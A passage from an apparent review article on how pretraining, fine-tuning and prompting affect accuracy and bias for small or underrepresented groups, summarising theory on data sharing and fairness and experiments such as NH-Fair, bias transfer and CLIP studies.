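The formula also shows that the mix of pretraining data matters to a group barely represented in it. For an agent with a tiny share of a huge pool, the error is close to 2s if one other agent supplied nearly all the data, but close to half that, s, if a great many agents supplied equal amounts. The more varied pool beats the agent's own data if the agent has fewer than m/s samples, which is 50 for a spread of 0.2 and 5 for a spread of 2.

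### Negative transfer and how adaptation limits it

The small hospital's loss at s = 2 is a case of negative transfer. The hospital uses the pooled estimate unchanged, as a clinic might use a pretrained recogniser without adapting it. It could instead take a weighted average of its own estimate and the pooled one. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the best weighted average always has a lower expected error than the agent's own data alone. In the example, it reduces the small hospital's error from 2 to 0.40 at s = 0.2 and to 1.34 at s = 2. The large hospital also gains very slightly, so the weighted average meets the no-harm condition.

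This guarantee requires the best weights, which depend on m and s, and a hospital with five patients can't estimate those well by itself. The guarantee is also an average over all the true values an agent might have, so it doesn't protect an agent that is unusually far from the others. With the best weights for s = 0.2, the other hospital's data makes up about 80% of the small hospital's estimate. If the two true averages are more than 1.7 days apart, about 2.7 times the typical distance, the mixture is worse than the small hospital's own data. Speakers of a very distinctive dialect may be in this position.

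One remedy is to weight each source of data separately. Yang, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, warn that methods that treat a population as one uniform source are prone to negative transfer when users differ greatly. They train a model for each person and learn how much weight to give every other user's data. Compared with population-level and other personalised models, this reduced prediction error by up to 10% on large health datasets and by about 25% where data were scarce. The larger gain where data were scarce fits the theory, though the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from sharing data.

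### Two ideas of fairness between agents

The small hospital has a higher error than the large one in every row of the table. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) formalises two views of whether this is fair. Egalitarian fairness requires that no hospital's error be more than some multiple of another's. This makes sense if a hospital has few records because it is poor. Proportional fairness rewards hospitals for contributing data, so a hospital with twice as many records should have half the error. This makes more sense if two hospitals have the same resources and one has put more effort into collecting records. For dialect speakers, the egalitarian view seems more plausible, since nobody chooses how many other people speak their dialect.

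Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if the largest agent has at most c × m/s samples, no agent's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. The extreme case is a tiny agent that joins a large one with n samples. The large agent's error is about m/n and the tiny agent's is about m/n + 2s, so their ratio is 1 + 2sn/m, which equals 1 + 2c when n = c × m/s. For the two hospitals, the limit is 4.8 at s = 0.2 and 39 at s = 2, while the actual ratios are 4.6 and 34. The limit therefore still allows large inequality when one agent has most of the data and the agents differ a lot.

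If each hospital uses only its own data, errors are exactly proportional, since the large hospital has 19 times as many patients and one nineteenth of the error. Pooling at s = 2 raises the ratio of the small hospital's error to the large one's from 19 to 34, which is worse than proportional. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the ratio can exceed proportionality only if at least one agent would do better alone, so voluntary sharing should end before that point. The ratio can't exceed proportionality if every agent gets its own best weighting of the others' estimates. People whose recordings are already part of a pretrained model have less protection, because they usually can't remove them.

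### A law for each group's loss

Most models estimate far more than one number, and some of what they learn is common to all groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose that the loss of group k follows

Lₖ ≈ aₖ/nₖ^p + cₖ/N^q + dₖ,

where nₖ is the number of training examples from the group and N is the number from all groups. Only the group's own data reduce the term with aₖ, anyone's data reduce the term with cₖ, and dₖ is a floor that no amount of data can lower.

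A simple case shows where the own-data term comes from. Suppose age affects recovery time in the same way in two groups, but one group takes a fixed number of extra days to recover. Data from both groups help to estimate the effect of age, but only that group's data help to estimate the extra days. The error in the estimate of the extra days is proportional to 1/nₖ.

Rolf and colleagues did not study pretraining in particular, but under their law it could help in two separate ways. In an invented illustration, a large group has 10,000 examples and a small one has 100. The own-data term is 1/√nₖ, the shared term is 10/√N and the floor is zero.

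| Scenario | Loss of the large group | Loss of the small group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Shared pool 100 times larger | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Each group needs a quarter as much own data | 0.005 + 0.10 = 0.105 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.045 |

If pretraining only adds general data to the pool, each group's loss falls by 0.09. The gap stays the same, but the ratio of the losses rises from 1.8 to 5.5 because the term for the small group's own data now makes up nearly all of its loss. If pretraining supplies features that let every group learn from fewer examples, the small group's loss falls ten times as much as the large group's, and the gap halves. Whether pretraining favours small groups therefore depends on whether it reduces their need for data of their own, and the law doesn't determine whether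 it does.

The law also weakens the argument that developers who care only about average error will neglect small groups. Extra data have diminishing returns, so a hundred more recordings reduce a small group's loss more than a large group's. If the groups differ only in size, average loss is lowest when a small group's share of the training data exceeds its share of users. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of users should supply about 19% of the data. In the toy model of Hashimoto and colleagues, by contrast, both groups share a single parameter, so a better fit for one is a worse fit for the other.

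Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets and found that it followed the main trends. In a set of skin images, for example, accuracy for patients aged 55 and over depended almost entirely on images from that age group, whereas accuracy for younger patients improved with images from both groups. But the fitted numbers were unstable. When they used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the best mix of two genres for a set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% over ten trials.

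In the law's formula more data never hurt, so the law also can't represent negative transfer, which occurred with the skin images. One study had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving out that study raised the chance that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one from 89.0% to 90.5% on images from the other studies.

### When a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters

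Developers who adapt a pretrained model have to decide whether to spend their budget on data from an underrepresented group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, argue that the right choice depends on how far apart the pretrained model places the groups. They measure this as the total variation distance between the groups' representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. This distance is the largest difference, over all regions, between the two groups' probabilities of having a representation in the region. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

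The comparison is between people with the same correct label, such as ill women with ill men. The word *maf* means different things to Chittagong and standard speakers, and a recogniser may represent its sound identically for both groups. But among recordings whose correct transcript is "measure", Chittagong speakers say *maf* and standard speakers say *map*, so the groups are far apart in this comparison.

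Suppose that this distance is at most ε for both ill and healthy patients. A last layer flags everyone whose representation falls in some region, so it detects nearly the same share of ill patients in both groups, and likewise clears nearly the same share of healthy ones. If accuracy gives ill and healthy patients equal weight, each group's accuracy is then within ε of the overall figure. This holds for any last layer, whatever mix of groups it was trained on. For two last layers trained on different mixes, it follows that

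change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points. The theorem implies that the mix hardly matters when the distance is small, but it doesn't prove that the mix matters when the distance is large.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether the distance between groups' representations also predicts how much a group's share of the fine-tuning data affects accuracy. They pretrained models on part of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on sets of equal size in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. When a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, the mix of red and green digits made almost no difference, but leaving out digits below five sharply reduced accuracy on those digits. The network's representations of high and low digits were about twice as far apart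 as its representations of red and green digits.

With full fine-tuning on chest X-rays, raising a group's share of the data from 0 to 100% improved accuracy on that group by an average of 3.4 points when the groups were frontal and side views, but by only 0.4 points when they were men and women. For skin images grouped by source, the improvement was 12.9 points. Across datasets, the correlation between how far apart the groups were and how much their accuracy depended on their share of the data ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 for full fine-tuning and training from scratch, and from 0.60 to 0.95 for two radiology models each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by type of image improved the radiology models' accuracy by two or three points, while balancing it by gender or race did little.

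The team also trained a model to keep the groups closer together. The distance between them fell by about 13%, and the effect of the mix on accuracy disappeared. This suggests that separation is a cause of the sensitivity, although the effect was only about one point to begin with.

The evidence against other explanations is weaker than Alloula and colleagues suggest. In their data on toxic online comments, groups with low initial accuracy benefited most from a larger share, with a correlation of 0.93, even though they conclude that initial accuracy doesn't reliably predict which groups benefit. An imbalance between toxic and harmless comments was an equally good predictor in that data. Distance has the advantage of working across all the datasets, but it is hard to measure for small groups because chance differences make them look further apart than they are.

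### What fair representations guarantee

Similar reasoning underlies fair representation learning, in which developers train a network to represent groups alike so that anyone who builds on it will get fair results. If the distance between two groups' representations is at most ε, the shares of each group that any last layer flags differ by at most ε. If the distance is at most ε both among ill patients and among healthy ones, the groups' detection rates and false-alarm rates differ by at most ε. These results are attractive for pretrained models because they cover tasks the developer never thought of.

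The guarantees assume that whoever adapts the model leaves the representation fixed and gives the last layer no other information about the person. Full fine-tuning and LoRA break the first assumption because they change the layers that produce the representation. In experiments by Alloula and colleagues, a group's loss depended up to ten times as strongly on the mix under full fine-tuning as when only the last layer changed. The guarantee for detection and false-alarm rates also has to be checked for each label, so it doesn't carry over automatically to a task with different labels.

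Representing groups alike can also make predictions worse. Suppose that 20% of group A and 40% of group B are ill, and that the representations of the two groups have exactly the same distribution. Any last layer must then flag the same share of each group as ill. If it flags 20%, for example, it is wrong for at least 20% of B. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the original data would have allowed a perfect diagnosis.

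### What survives a change of population

A model that treats groups alike in one hospital may not do so in another. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how much the disparity between groups can grow when a model is used on new data without retraining. Each limit covers the worst case, given an assumed maximum shift in each group's data.

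One of their theorems covers label shift, in which an illness becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If 20% of each group are ill, it flags 24% of each. At a new hospital, each group's illness rate might be up to 10 points higher or lower. Each group's flagged share can then move by up to 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.10), or 7 points, so the gap between the groups can reach 14 points. The gap is that large if illness rises to 30% in one group and falls to 10% in the other, and it is zero if both rates change by the same amount.

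A less accurate model, which flags 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, has a limit of only 4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees of fairness. The trade-off is a reason to doubt the measure more than the accurate model, since the gap arises only because one group is now ill more often, and detection and false-alarm rates don't change under label shift.

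Another theorem limits how much the share of a group that a model flags can change under covariate shift, where only the mix of patients changes. This limit can be loose. Suppose half of a group's patients are of types that become 1.5 times as common, and the other half are of types that become half as common. If the model flags 24% of the group, the theorem's limit is a change of 21 percentage points, but the largest possible change is 12.

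Chen and colleagues compared their limits with real changes in about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For models trained on 2014 data and applied in 2018, the limit on the gap between men and women was larger than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. When the models moved from one state to another, the limit was useful for only some decision thresholds. Neither theorem covers a combination of label shift and covariate shift, and both limit the gaps between groups rather than predict which groups gain. With pretrained models, a clinic also rarely knows enough about the training data to say how far its own patients differ from that data.

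### From simple models to large networks

These theories all predict that groups with little data can gain or lose the most from pretraining, and that the outcome depends on how much their data differ from the pooled data. They also predict that adaptation prevents most of the losses, and that a group's own data are most valuable when the pretrained model separates that group from the others. Adding general data should help every group, but it should still leave a small group with the errors that only its own data can fix.

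Large neural networks violate several of the assumptions behind these predictions. The formulas for pooled estimates extend to linear regression, but only if there are far more examples than coefficients. With D coefficients, the own-data error is mD/(n − D − 1), which is meaningless unless n is greater than D + 1. A clinic that fine-tunes millions of weights on a few hours of speech has far too few examples for this formula to apply. Networks often learn well from so little data because they start from pretrained weights, which the formula doesn't account for.

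The simple model probably also exaggerates how much groups compete, because it has only one parameter for everyone. It treats the differences between agents as random, but real dialects form families. Recordings from a neighbouring dialect may help a great deal, while those from a distant one may not help at all, so a single figure for how much agents differ is a poor guide to how much any particular group will gain.

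In the favourable scenario, pretraining reduced every group's need for its own data by the same factor, but the subgroup loss law also allows the reduction to differ between groups. A network that has learned its features mostly from standard Bengali may reduce that need a lot for Tangail speakers and very little for Chittagong speakers. The small group would then have both the least data and the least useful features. Even correct predictions of error would not be enough to determine who is better off, particularly when several providers compete for the same users.

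## Experiments on pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The theory leaves open whether pretraining reduces a small group's need for its own data as much as a large group's. Experimenters can test this by training the same network on the same task twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and comparing the results for each group. Other experiments start with a pretrained model that has a known bias and test whether adapting the model removes it.

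### Starting from pretrained or random weights

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* introduced NH-Fair, a benchmark that includes the broadest comparison of this kind. The comparison uses seven image datasets, each with two groups.

| Dataset | Images | What the model must recognise | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | wavy hair | men, women |
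| UTKFace | 23,000 | gender | white people, others |
| FairFace | 100,000 | ethnicity | men, women |
| Facet | 30,000 | whether a face is visible | men, women |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | malignant skin lesions | younger, older patients |
| Fitz17k | 17,000 | malignant skin conditions | lighter, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | waterbirds or landbirds | water, land in the background |

On each dataset, the team trained networks from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet, using the same range of settings for both. Pretraining harmed neither group and usually helped both. The overall improvement was clearest on small datasets such as Fitz17k and Waterbirds, but pretraining didn't consistently narrow the gap between the groups. The loss law of Rolf and colleagues predicts roughly this pattern if pretraining mainly adds general data.

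The team presents this comparison as scatter plots, without a table of each group's gain or a test of its statistical significance. Even the smallest group makes up about a quarter of its dataset, so the result is weak evidence about people who are nearly absent from the data, as speakers of a rare dialect often are.

*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of more pretraining by comparing a standard network pretrained on 1.3 million ImageNet photos with networks of up to 380 million weights, some of them pretrained on 300 million photos. The team fine-tuned them all to read mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. The best network named the right skin condition 5.3 percentage points more often than the standard one. Results improved for nearly all subgroups by skin tone, sex and breast density, though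 by different amounts. They got worse for one category of breast density with the largest network, until the team pretrained that network on the largest photo collection.

The same study bears on how much local data a hospital needs. The largest network matched the baseline with 62% of the mammography data, 41% of the X-rays and 30% of the skin images. Those figures cover all patients together, so it's unclear whether the reduction was as large for rare groups. The baseline was also pretrained, so the study can't isolate what any group gained from pretraining.

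### How NH-Fair compares training methods

Papers often report that a new method for reducing gaps between groups beats standard training, but the comparison depends on how much effort went into the standard model. In NH-Fair, the gap on Facet ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 points depending only on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully and leaves the standard one on its default settings can easily produce an improvement as large as that difference.

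NH-Fair first trains many models by standard training and records the best accuracy that any of them reaches for each group. It then picks the model closest to those best accuracies as the baseline. Suppose one model is 90% accurate for group A and 80% for group B, and another is 88% accurate for A and 84% for B. The best accuracies are 90% for A and 84% for B. The first model is four points short for B and the second is two points short for A, so the second becomes the baseline. If A made up 80% of users, a developer choosing by average accuracy alone would have picked the first model, which averages 88% against 87.2% for the second.

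In the second stage, the team looks for versions of each bias-reduction method that are more accurate than this baseline for both groups, and picks the one with the smallest gap between them. If there are none, it picks the version with the smallest gap among those that help the worse-served group at the other's expense. If every version harms both groups, it picks the one closest to the baseline. This puts the no-harm condition ahead of equality, so a version that narrows the gap by lowering accuracy for the better-served group can be chosen only if no version improves accuracy for both.

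The team tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and averaged the final results over five runs. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat standard training. One of them, which adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective, reduced the gap on CelebA from 6.8 points to 5.9. But it also lowered accuracy for the worse-served group from 83.8% to 83.2%, so accuracy improved for neither group.

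RandAugment, the most successful method, doesn't use group labels. It applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images, so the network trains on more varied examples. On test images, it performed at least as well as the baseline for both groups on all seven datasets, while no other method did so on more than four. It raised average accuracy on FairFace from 66.8% to 68.4%.

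According to the benchmark's summary, RandAugment also consistently improves parity, but the benchmark's results don't support that if parity means a smaller accuracy gap. The gap narrowed on only two datasets, Facet and Fitz17k. It widened on the other five, usually by a fraction of a point, because the better-served group gained slightly more. The results are still good evidence that developers can help all groups at once.

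The results also show how easily a method can look harmless during development. Retraining only the last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group, improved accuracy for both groups in all seven datasets when measured on the images the team used to select models. On new test images, it improved accuracy for both groups in only two of the datasets.

### Large models that only receive a prompt

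NH-Fair also tests large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. These models were trained on far more varied images, so one might expect the gaps to disappear. The tests use the five non-medical datasets and give the models no further training. One question, for example, is whether the person in a photo has wavy hair.

Results depended a lot on the task. In classifying the gender of people in UTKFace photos, the largest Gemma 3 model was 97.3% accurate with a gap of 0.9 points, while the smaller network with standard training was 92.8% accurate with a gap of 2.3 points. In labeling wavy hair in CelebA photos, Llama 4 Scout, the most accurate of the large models in the main comparison, was 83.7% accurate, below the small network's 86.6%, and had a larger gap. "Wavy" is a vague word, and a network fine-tuned on CelebA can learn how its annotators applied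 it, which prompting alone doesn't teach a model.

A smaller gap between groups sometimes came with lower accuracy for both. On Facet, one version of the LLaVA model had a gap of 0.7 points and a worst-group accuracy of 58.0%, compared with 4.3 points and 64.3% for the small network.

The large models had more pretraining, a different design and no fine-tuning, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one difference. They do show that broad pretraining followed by a simple prompt doesn't guarantee equal performance. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on the same photos.

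### Pretraining on tables that describe nobody

Gaps between groups could come from what a model learned in pretraining or from the task's own data. A model pretrained on data that describe no real people helps to separate these explanations. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, learned from about 100 million tables that a computer program generated, so it can't have picked up a stereotype about women or Black people from them.

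Schiffman (2025), in *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?*, compared TabPFN with three conventional methods on data about income, reoffending and credit. For the income data, he measured the share of people with high incomes that each model identified, and how much that share differed between men and women. The table gives this difference before and after he set separate decision thresholds for men and women.

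| Model | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (combines many decision trees) | 8.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| TabPFN | 9.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 10.2 points | 2.9 points |

The paper's summary emphasises that logistic regression had a gap 3.4 times smaller than TabPFN's, but this compares logistic regression after the adjustment with TabPFN before it. When both models get the same treatment, TabPFN's gap is slightly smaller, and Schiffman found no statistically significant differences between the models' unadjusted gaps.

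Pretraining on artificial data thus neither visibly improved nor worsened fairness. Four very different models produced similar gaps, so the gaps most likely come from the income data. For all four models, the adjustment that narrowed the gap also slightly lowered the worse-served group's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with high and with lower incomes. For TabPFN, it fell from 74.4% to 72.9%.

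### An early warning about transfer

Researchers worried about the side effects of reusing a model well before today's large networks. Lan and Huan (2017), in *Discriminatory Transfer*, predicted whether 1,994 American communities had high crime rates. They split the communities in two, for example by income, trained a linear model on one part and then used it to help train a model for the other. The new weights w minimise

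average of (prediction − true value)² + λ × (squared distance between w and w′),

where w′ are the weights of the old model. If λ is zero, the old model has no influence. The larger λ is, the more closely the new model must resemble the old one.

Raising λ from zero at first improved accuracy, as one would hope with few training examples, but it also widened the gap in detection rates between mostly Black communities and others. Lan and Huan saw this pattern, which they called discriminatory transfer, in all four ways of splitting the data. When they began with an old model that treated the two types of community almost equally, fairness first worsened and then recovered while accuracy was still rising, so accuracy and fairness did not always conflict.

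The study reports overall accuracy and a ratio of detection rates, which aren't enough to work out each group's gain. Predictions may have improved for both types of community, but more for one. All four settings also came from a single dataset. Still, the formula describes a real tension, because the pull towards the old model that protects against overfitting on a small dataset also preserves the old model's flaws.

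### How a bias can survive fine-tuning

Modern fine-tuning has no explicit λ, but it can preserve old associations just as well. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns it into a probability p. When it trains on an example whose correct answer is y (either 0 or 1), each weight changes by

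change in wᵢ = −(step size) × (p − y) × xᵢ.

If x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example, w₂ never changes, however long the training lasts. Suppose x₂ records a sound that occurs only in the Chittagong dialect, and the clinic fine-tunes on recordings from Tangail. w₂ then keeps its pretrained value, which affects the output whenever a Chittagong speaker makes that sound. More generally, a classifier with more inputs than fine-tuning examples always has some combinations of weights that the examples can't change.

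Large networks are not linear, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on images. They added an artificial pattern to some of the pretraining images of one type of object, which taught the network to link the pattern with that object. The fine-tuning data for the new tasks did not contain the pattern, but the fine-tuned networks still made more mistakes when it appeared in a test image. The effect was stronger when the team retrained only the last layer, but it remained when they retrained the whole network.

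The team then tried to remove the link by spreading the pattern evenly over all categories in the fine-tuning data. This worked when they fine-tuned every layer, but part of the bias remained when they fine-tuned only the last one.

Ordinary features behaved in much the same way. In one experiment, people appeared in all the pretraining photos of dogs but in none of those of cats. After fine-tuning on photos without people, the network was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture. In another, most of the pretraining photos showed older men or younger women. The network still associated men with old age after the team fine-tuned it on photos of women only, half of them young and half old. When the team retrained only the last layer, the association remained even if the new photos contained equal numbers of young and old people of both sexes.

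The team had chosen photos to exaggerate the biases in these two experiments. It also found biases already present in standard ImageNet models, such as a link between yellow circles and tennis balls. These biases carried over to a new task that had no category for tennis balls, and networks trained from scratch on that task didn't have them.

### When the new data contain the same bias

If the fine-tuning data have the same bias as the pretraining data, it is much harder to tell which of them gave the adapted model its bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned it to infer people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and to recognise toxic remarks among nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments.

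They measured the bias of the pretrained model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". For the fine-tuned model, they took people who had a given occupation and compared how often the model recognised it from biographies that used "she" and from those that used "he". They then altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning by adding random noise to its word representations, applying a method that subtracts gender associations from them, or replacing all of its weights with random ones.

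None of this made much difference to the occupation classifier, which was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one with or without the subtraction. Pretraining raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3% but left the bias largely unchanged. The bias of a network without any pretraining followed nearly the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

A statistical analysis linked the differences between women's and men's recognition rates more closely to the fine-tuning data than to the pretrained model. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A change in the pretrained model as large as the one the subtraction method achieved for nurses was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in this ratio.

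A pretrained model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments often flagged harmless ones because they contained a word such as "gay". Steed and colleagues deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned one of 50 such identity terms, but the model's bias hardly changed, and its pattern still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. In a network without pretraining, the same deletion removed the pattern, and the correlation fell to 0.09.

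The model probably had two sources for the same prejudice. It could learn that "gay" often appears in insults from either pretraining or the fine-tuning comments, so removing only one source did little. The finding that changes to the pretrained model are mostly futile therefore applies when the fine-tuning data is still biased, and doesn't show that the pretrained model contributes nothing.

### How much fine-tuning data it takes

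Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, varied the amount of fine-tuning data. They trained one network to tell men from women in photos, which made it very sensitive to gender, and three comparison networks, one each for recognising hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes in CelebA, with 1,024 photos for each task. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false positives, where the network detects an attribute that isn't there.

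The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the comparison networks for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Bias was more likely to carry over when an attribute was strongly associated with one gender in the fine-tuning photos, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. In both cases, a network can easily use gender as a shortcut for predicting the attribute. Both effects were estimated in a regression with only 22 observations, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

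The difference between the pretrained networks disappeared with more photos, at about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. On small datasets, a network trained from scratch was less biased than either pretrained network but also much less accurate. It matched their accuracy only when trained on the full set of about 130,000 photos.

That last result qualifies NH-Fair's more favourable one, because a pretrained network can make fewer errors overall and still distribute one type of error less equally. Both results come from comparing pretrained with random weights, but NH-Fair's no-harm result is about each group's accuracy, while Wang and Russakovsky measured a difference in false positives.

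### Repairing a model through its fine-tuning data

Few developers can change a model's pretraining data, but most can choose the examples they use to adapt it. Wang and Russakovsky tested how much this choice can correct a bias inherited from pretraining. In one fine-tuning set of 1,024 photos, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. After fine-tuning on these photos, the most accurate pretrained network had a false-positive rate 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Performance in the table is the chance that the network ranks a random photo with the attribute above a random photo without it.

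| Women's share of people with bags under their eyes | Performance | Difference in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

The first step did not measurably reduce performance, and the second reduced it slightly. Women's share of the test photos stayed at 20%, so the best fine-tuning data were not the most representative, and a developer may have to overcorrect.

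Changing the mix in this way requires new photos. A developer who has none can instead give more weight to the existing photos of the rarer combination, but this helped less. At an effective share of 40%, the difference in false positives was 17 points and performance was 0.86.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, where a pretrained model has rarely or never seen some versions of a thing. Most photos in ImageNet and COCO, two standard collections, come from richer parts of the world, while Dollar Street is a geographically diverse collection of photos of everyday objects. The team fine-tuned two networks on 128 photos, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, and tested whether the right object was among each network's top five predictions for new Dollar Street photos. It was 8.4% of the time for the network pretrained on ImageNet, and 13.1% for one pretrained on GeoDE,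 a dataset designed to be geographically diverse.

The team then raised the share of Dollar Street photos in the fine-tuning set to 20% by replacing about 13 of the 128 photos. The ImageNet network's accuracy on Dollar Street rose to 21.7%, well above what the better pretraining data had achieved. This is encouraging for a clinic that can record a few more dialect speakers but can't retrain a recogniser from scratch. But the network is still of little use, because it misses the right object in nearly four out of five photos even with five guesses. These figures also don't measure the gap in accuracy between Dollar Street and photos from richer places.

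Small changes to the fine-tuning data don't always make up for gaps in pretraining. In an artificial version of the same problem, the researchers combined pairs of CelebA attributes into single categories, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair", and fine-tuned a network that had been pretrained on only one attribute from each pair. Raising the neglected attribute's share of the fine-tuning photos from 10% to 30% made up for the deficit in 6 of 12 pairs when there were 128 photos, and in 8 when there were 1,024.

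A similar fix worked much less well for Steed and colleagues. They balanced the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation, but the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. This is probably because balancing the numbers doesn't change the text. The biographies contained no pronouns, so the classifier must have relied on other words that men and women use differently when they describe the same job. In the face photos, the misleading cue was gender itself, and changing the mix made that cue less useful. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of data and the measure of bias, so this explanation is plausible rather than established.

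### Biases after prompting

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so one would expect it to preserve more of the model's bias than fine-tuning does. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, supports this for models that generate text. The correlation between pretrained models' biases and their biases after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender in a task where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion.

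The researchers also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. Some helped in particular cases, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. The researchers conclude that correcting the pretrained model may be the better way to prevent bias in later tasks. Steed and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice for fine-tuning.

The high correlation between the biases before and after prompting shows that the pattern of bias persists, but it doesn't measure how much weaker the bias may have become. If a prompt halved every bias, the correlation would still be 1, because their relative sizes would not change.

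### Twenty-nine pretrained models and no clear link

*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found no such persistence in CLIP models. CLIP is a type of network that learns from captioned images, and developers often use it as the visual part of a larger system. The team measured social biases in 29 CLIP models, then chose ten with similar general accuracy and connected each to the same language model. They kept both parts frozen and trained only a small network that translates CLIP's output into a form the language model can use. The resulting systems could describe images and answer questions about them.

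The team then calculated 28 correlations between biases in the CLIP models and biases in the finished systems, across different measures, tasks and groups. The highest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. A CLIP model that worked better for lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to a system that also worked better for them.

With ten models, however, this is a weak test, because a true correlation of 0.5 would reach the usual threshold for significance only about a third of the time. The bias of a CLIP model also depended on which images the team used to measure it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest of all 29 on pictures with guitars. If a single score describes a model's bias so poorly, it can't predict much about the bias of a system built on that model.

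Ramos and colleagues propose that training made the ten systems alike because all ten adjusted to the same frozen language model and lost most of what had distinguished them, including their different biases. They measured how similarly the models arranged the same set of images, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average between pairs of models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it.

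This would explain the missing correlations, but the finished systems may still be biased. All ten may have acquired the same bias from the language model, which is also a pretrained model, or from their shared training data. A correlation across systems can't detect a bias they all have to the same degree.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results are easier to reconcile when they are arranged by how much of the model changed and what it learned from.

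| What changed | New data | Did the old bias persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompting) | the prompt | yes, in a similar pattern |
| Last layer | photos with the bias balanced out | yes, in part |
| All layers | photos without the relevant feature | yes, but more weakly |
| All layers | 1,024 face photos | for 4 of 11 attributes |
| All layers | about 4,000 face photos | no clear difference left in the two attributes tracked |
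| All layers | over 100,000 texts with a similar bias | hard to separate from the new data's own bias |
| A connector between two frozen models | over 500,000 images with text | no significant link |

Retraining more layers generally weakens an inherited bias. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that balanced data couldn't remove the biases Salman and colleagues found because layers were frozen. That explanation fits the experiments in which balancing worked only if the whole network could change, but it can't be complete, because some biases survived even when Salman and colleagues retrained every layer. The CLIP study doesn't fit the general pattern either, because both of its large models were frozen, yet differences between the CLIP models did not visibly carry over. A trained connector can apparently discard or rearrange much of a frozen model's output.

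The amount of new data matters too, but only if the data contradict the bias. A few thousand photos were enough to overwrite a link between gender and bags under the eyes because they included many people who didn't fit it. The argument from the linear classifier implies that a million photos without any people would not have taught the network to ignore gender.

The studies also use different tests of persistence. Steed and colleagues and Ramos and colleagues ask whether a more biased pretrained model leads to a more biased adapted one. *Bias after Prompting* compares biases before and after adaptation. The first test could show no link even if a model passed on its bias in full, because all the pretrained models compared had the same bias or because the fine-tuning data would have taught it anyway.

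If prompting preserves the most bias, organizations with the fewest resources are likely to end up with the most biased models. A hospital chain with engineers and thousands of local recordings can retrain a model to correct its errors for particular groups. A small clinic that can only write a prompt depends almost entirely on what the developer put into the model, including how well the training data represented the clinic's patients.

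## Experiments that change a model's size

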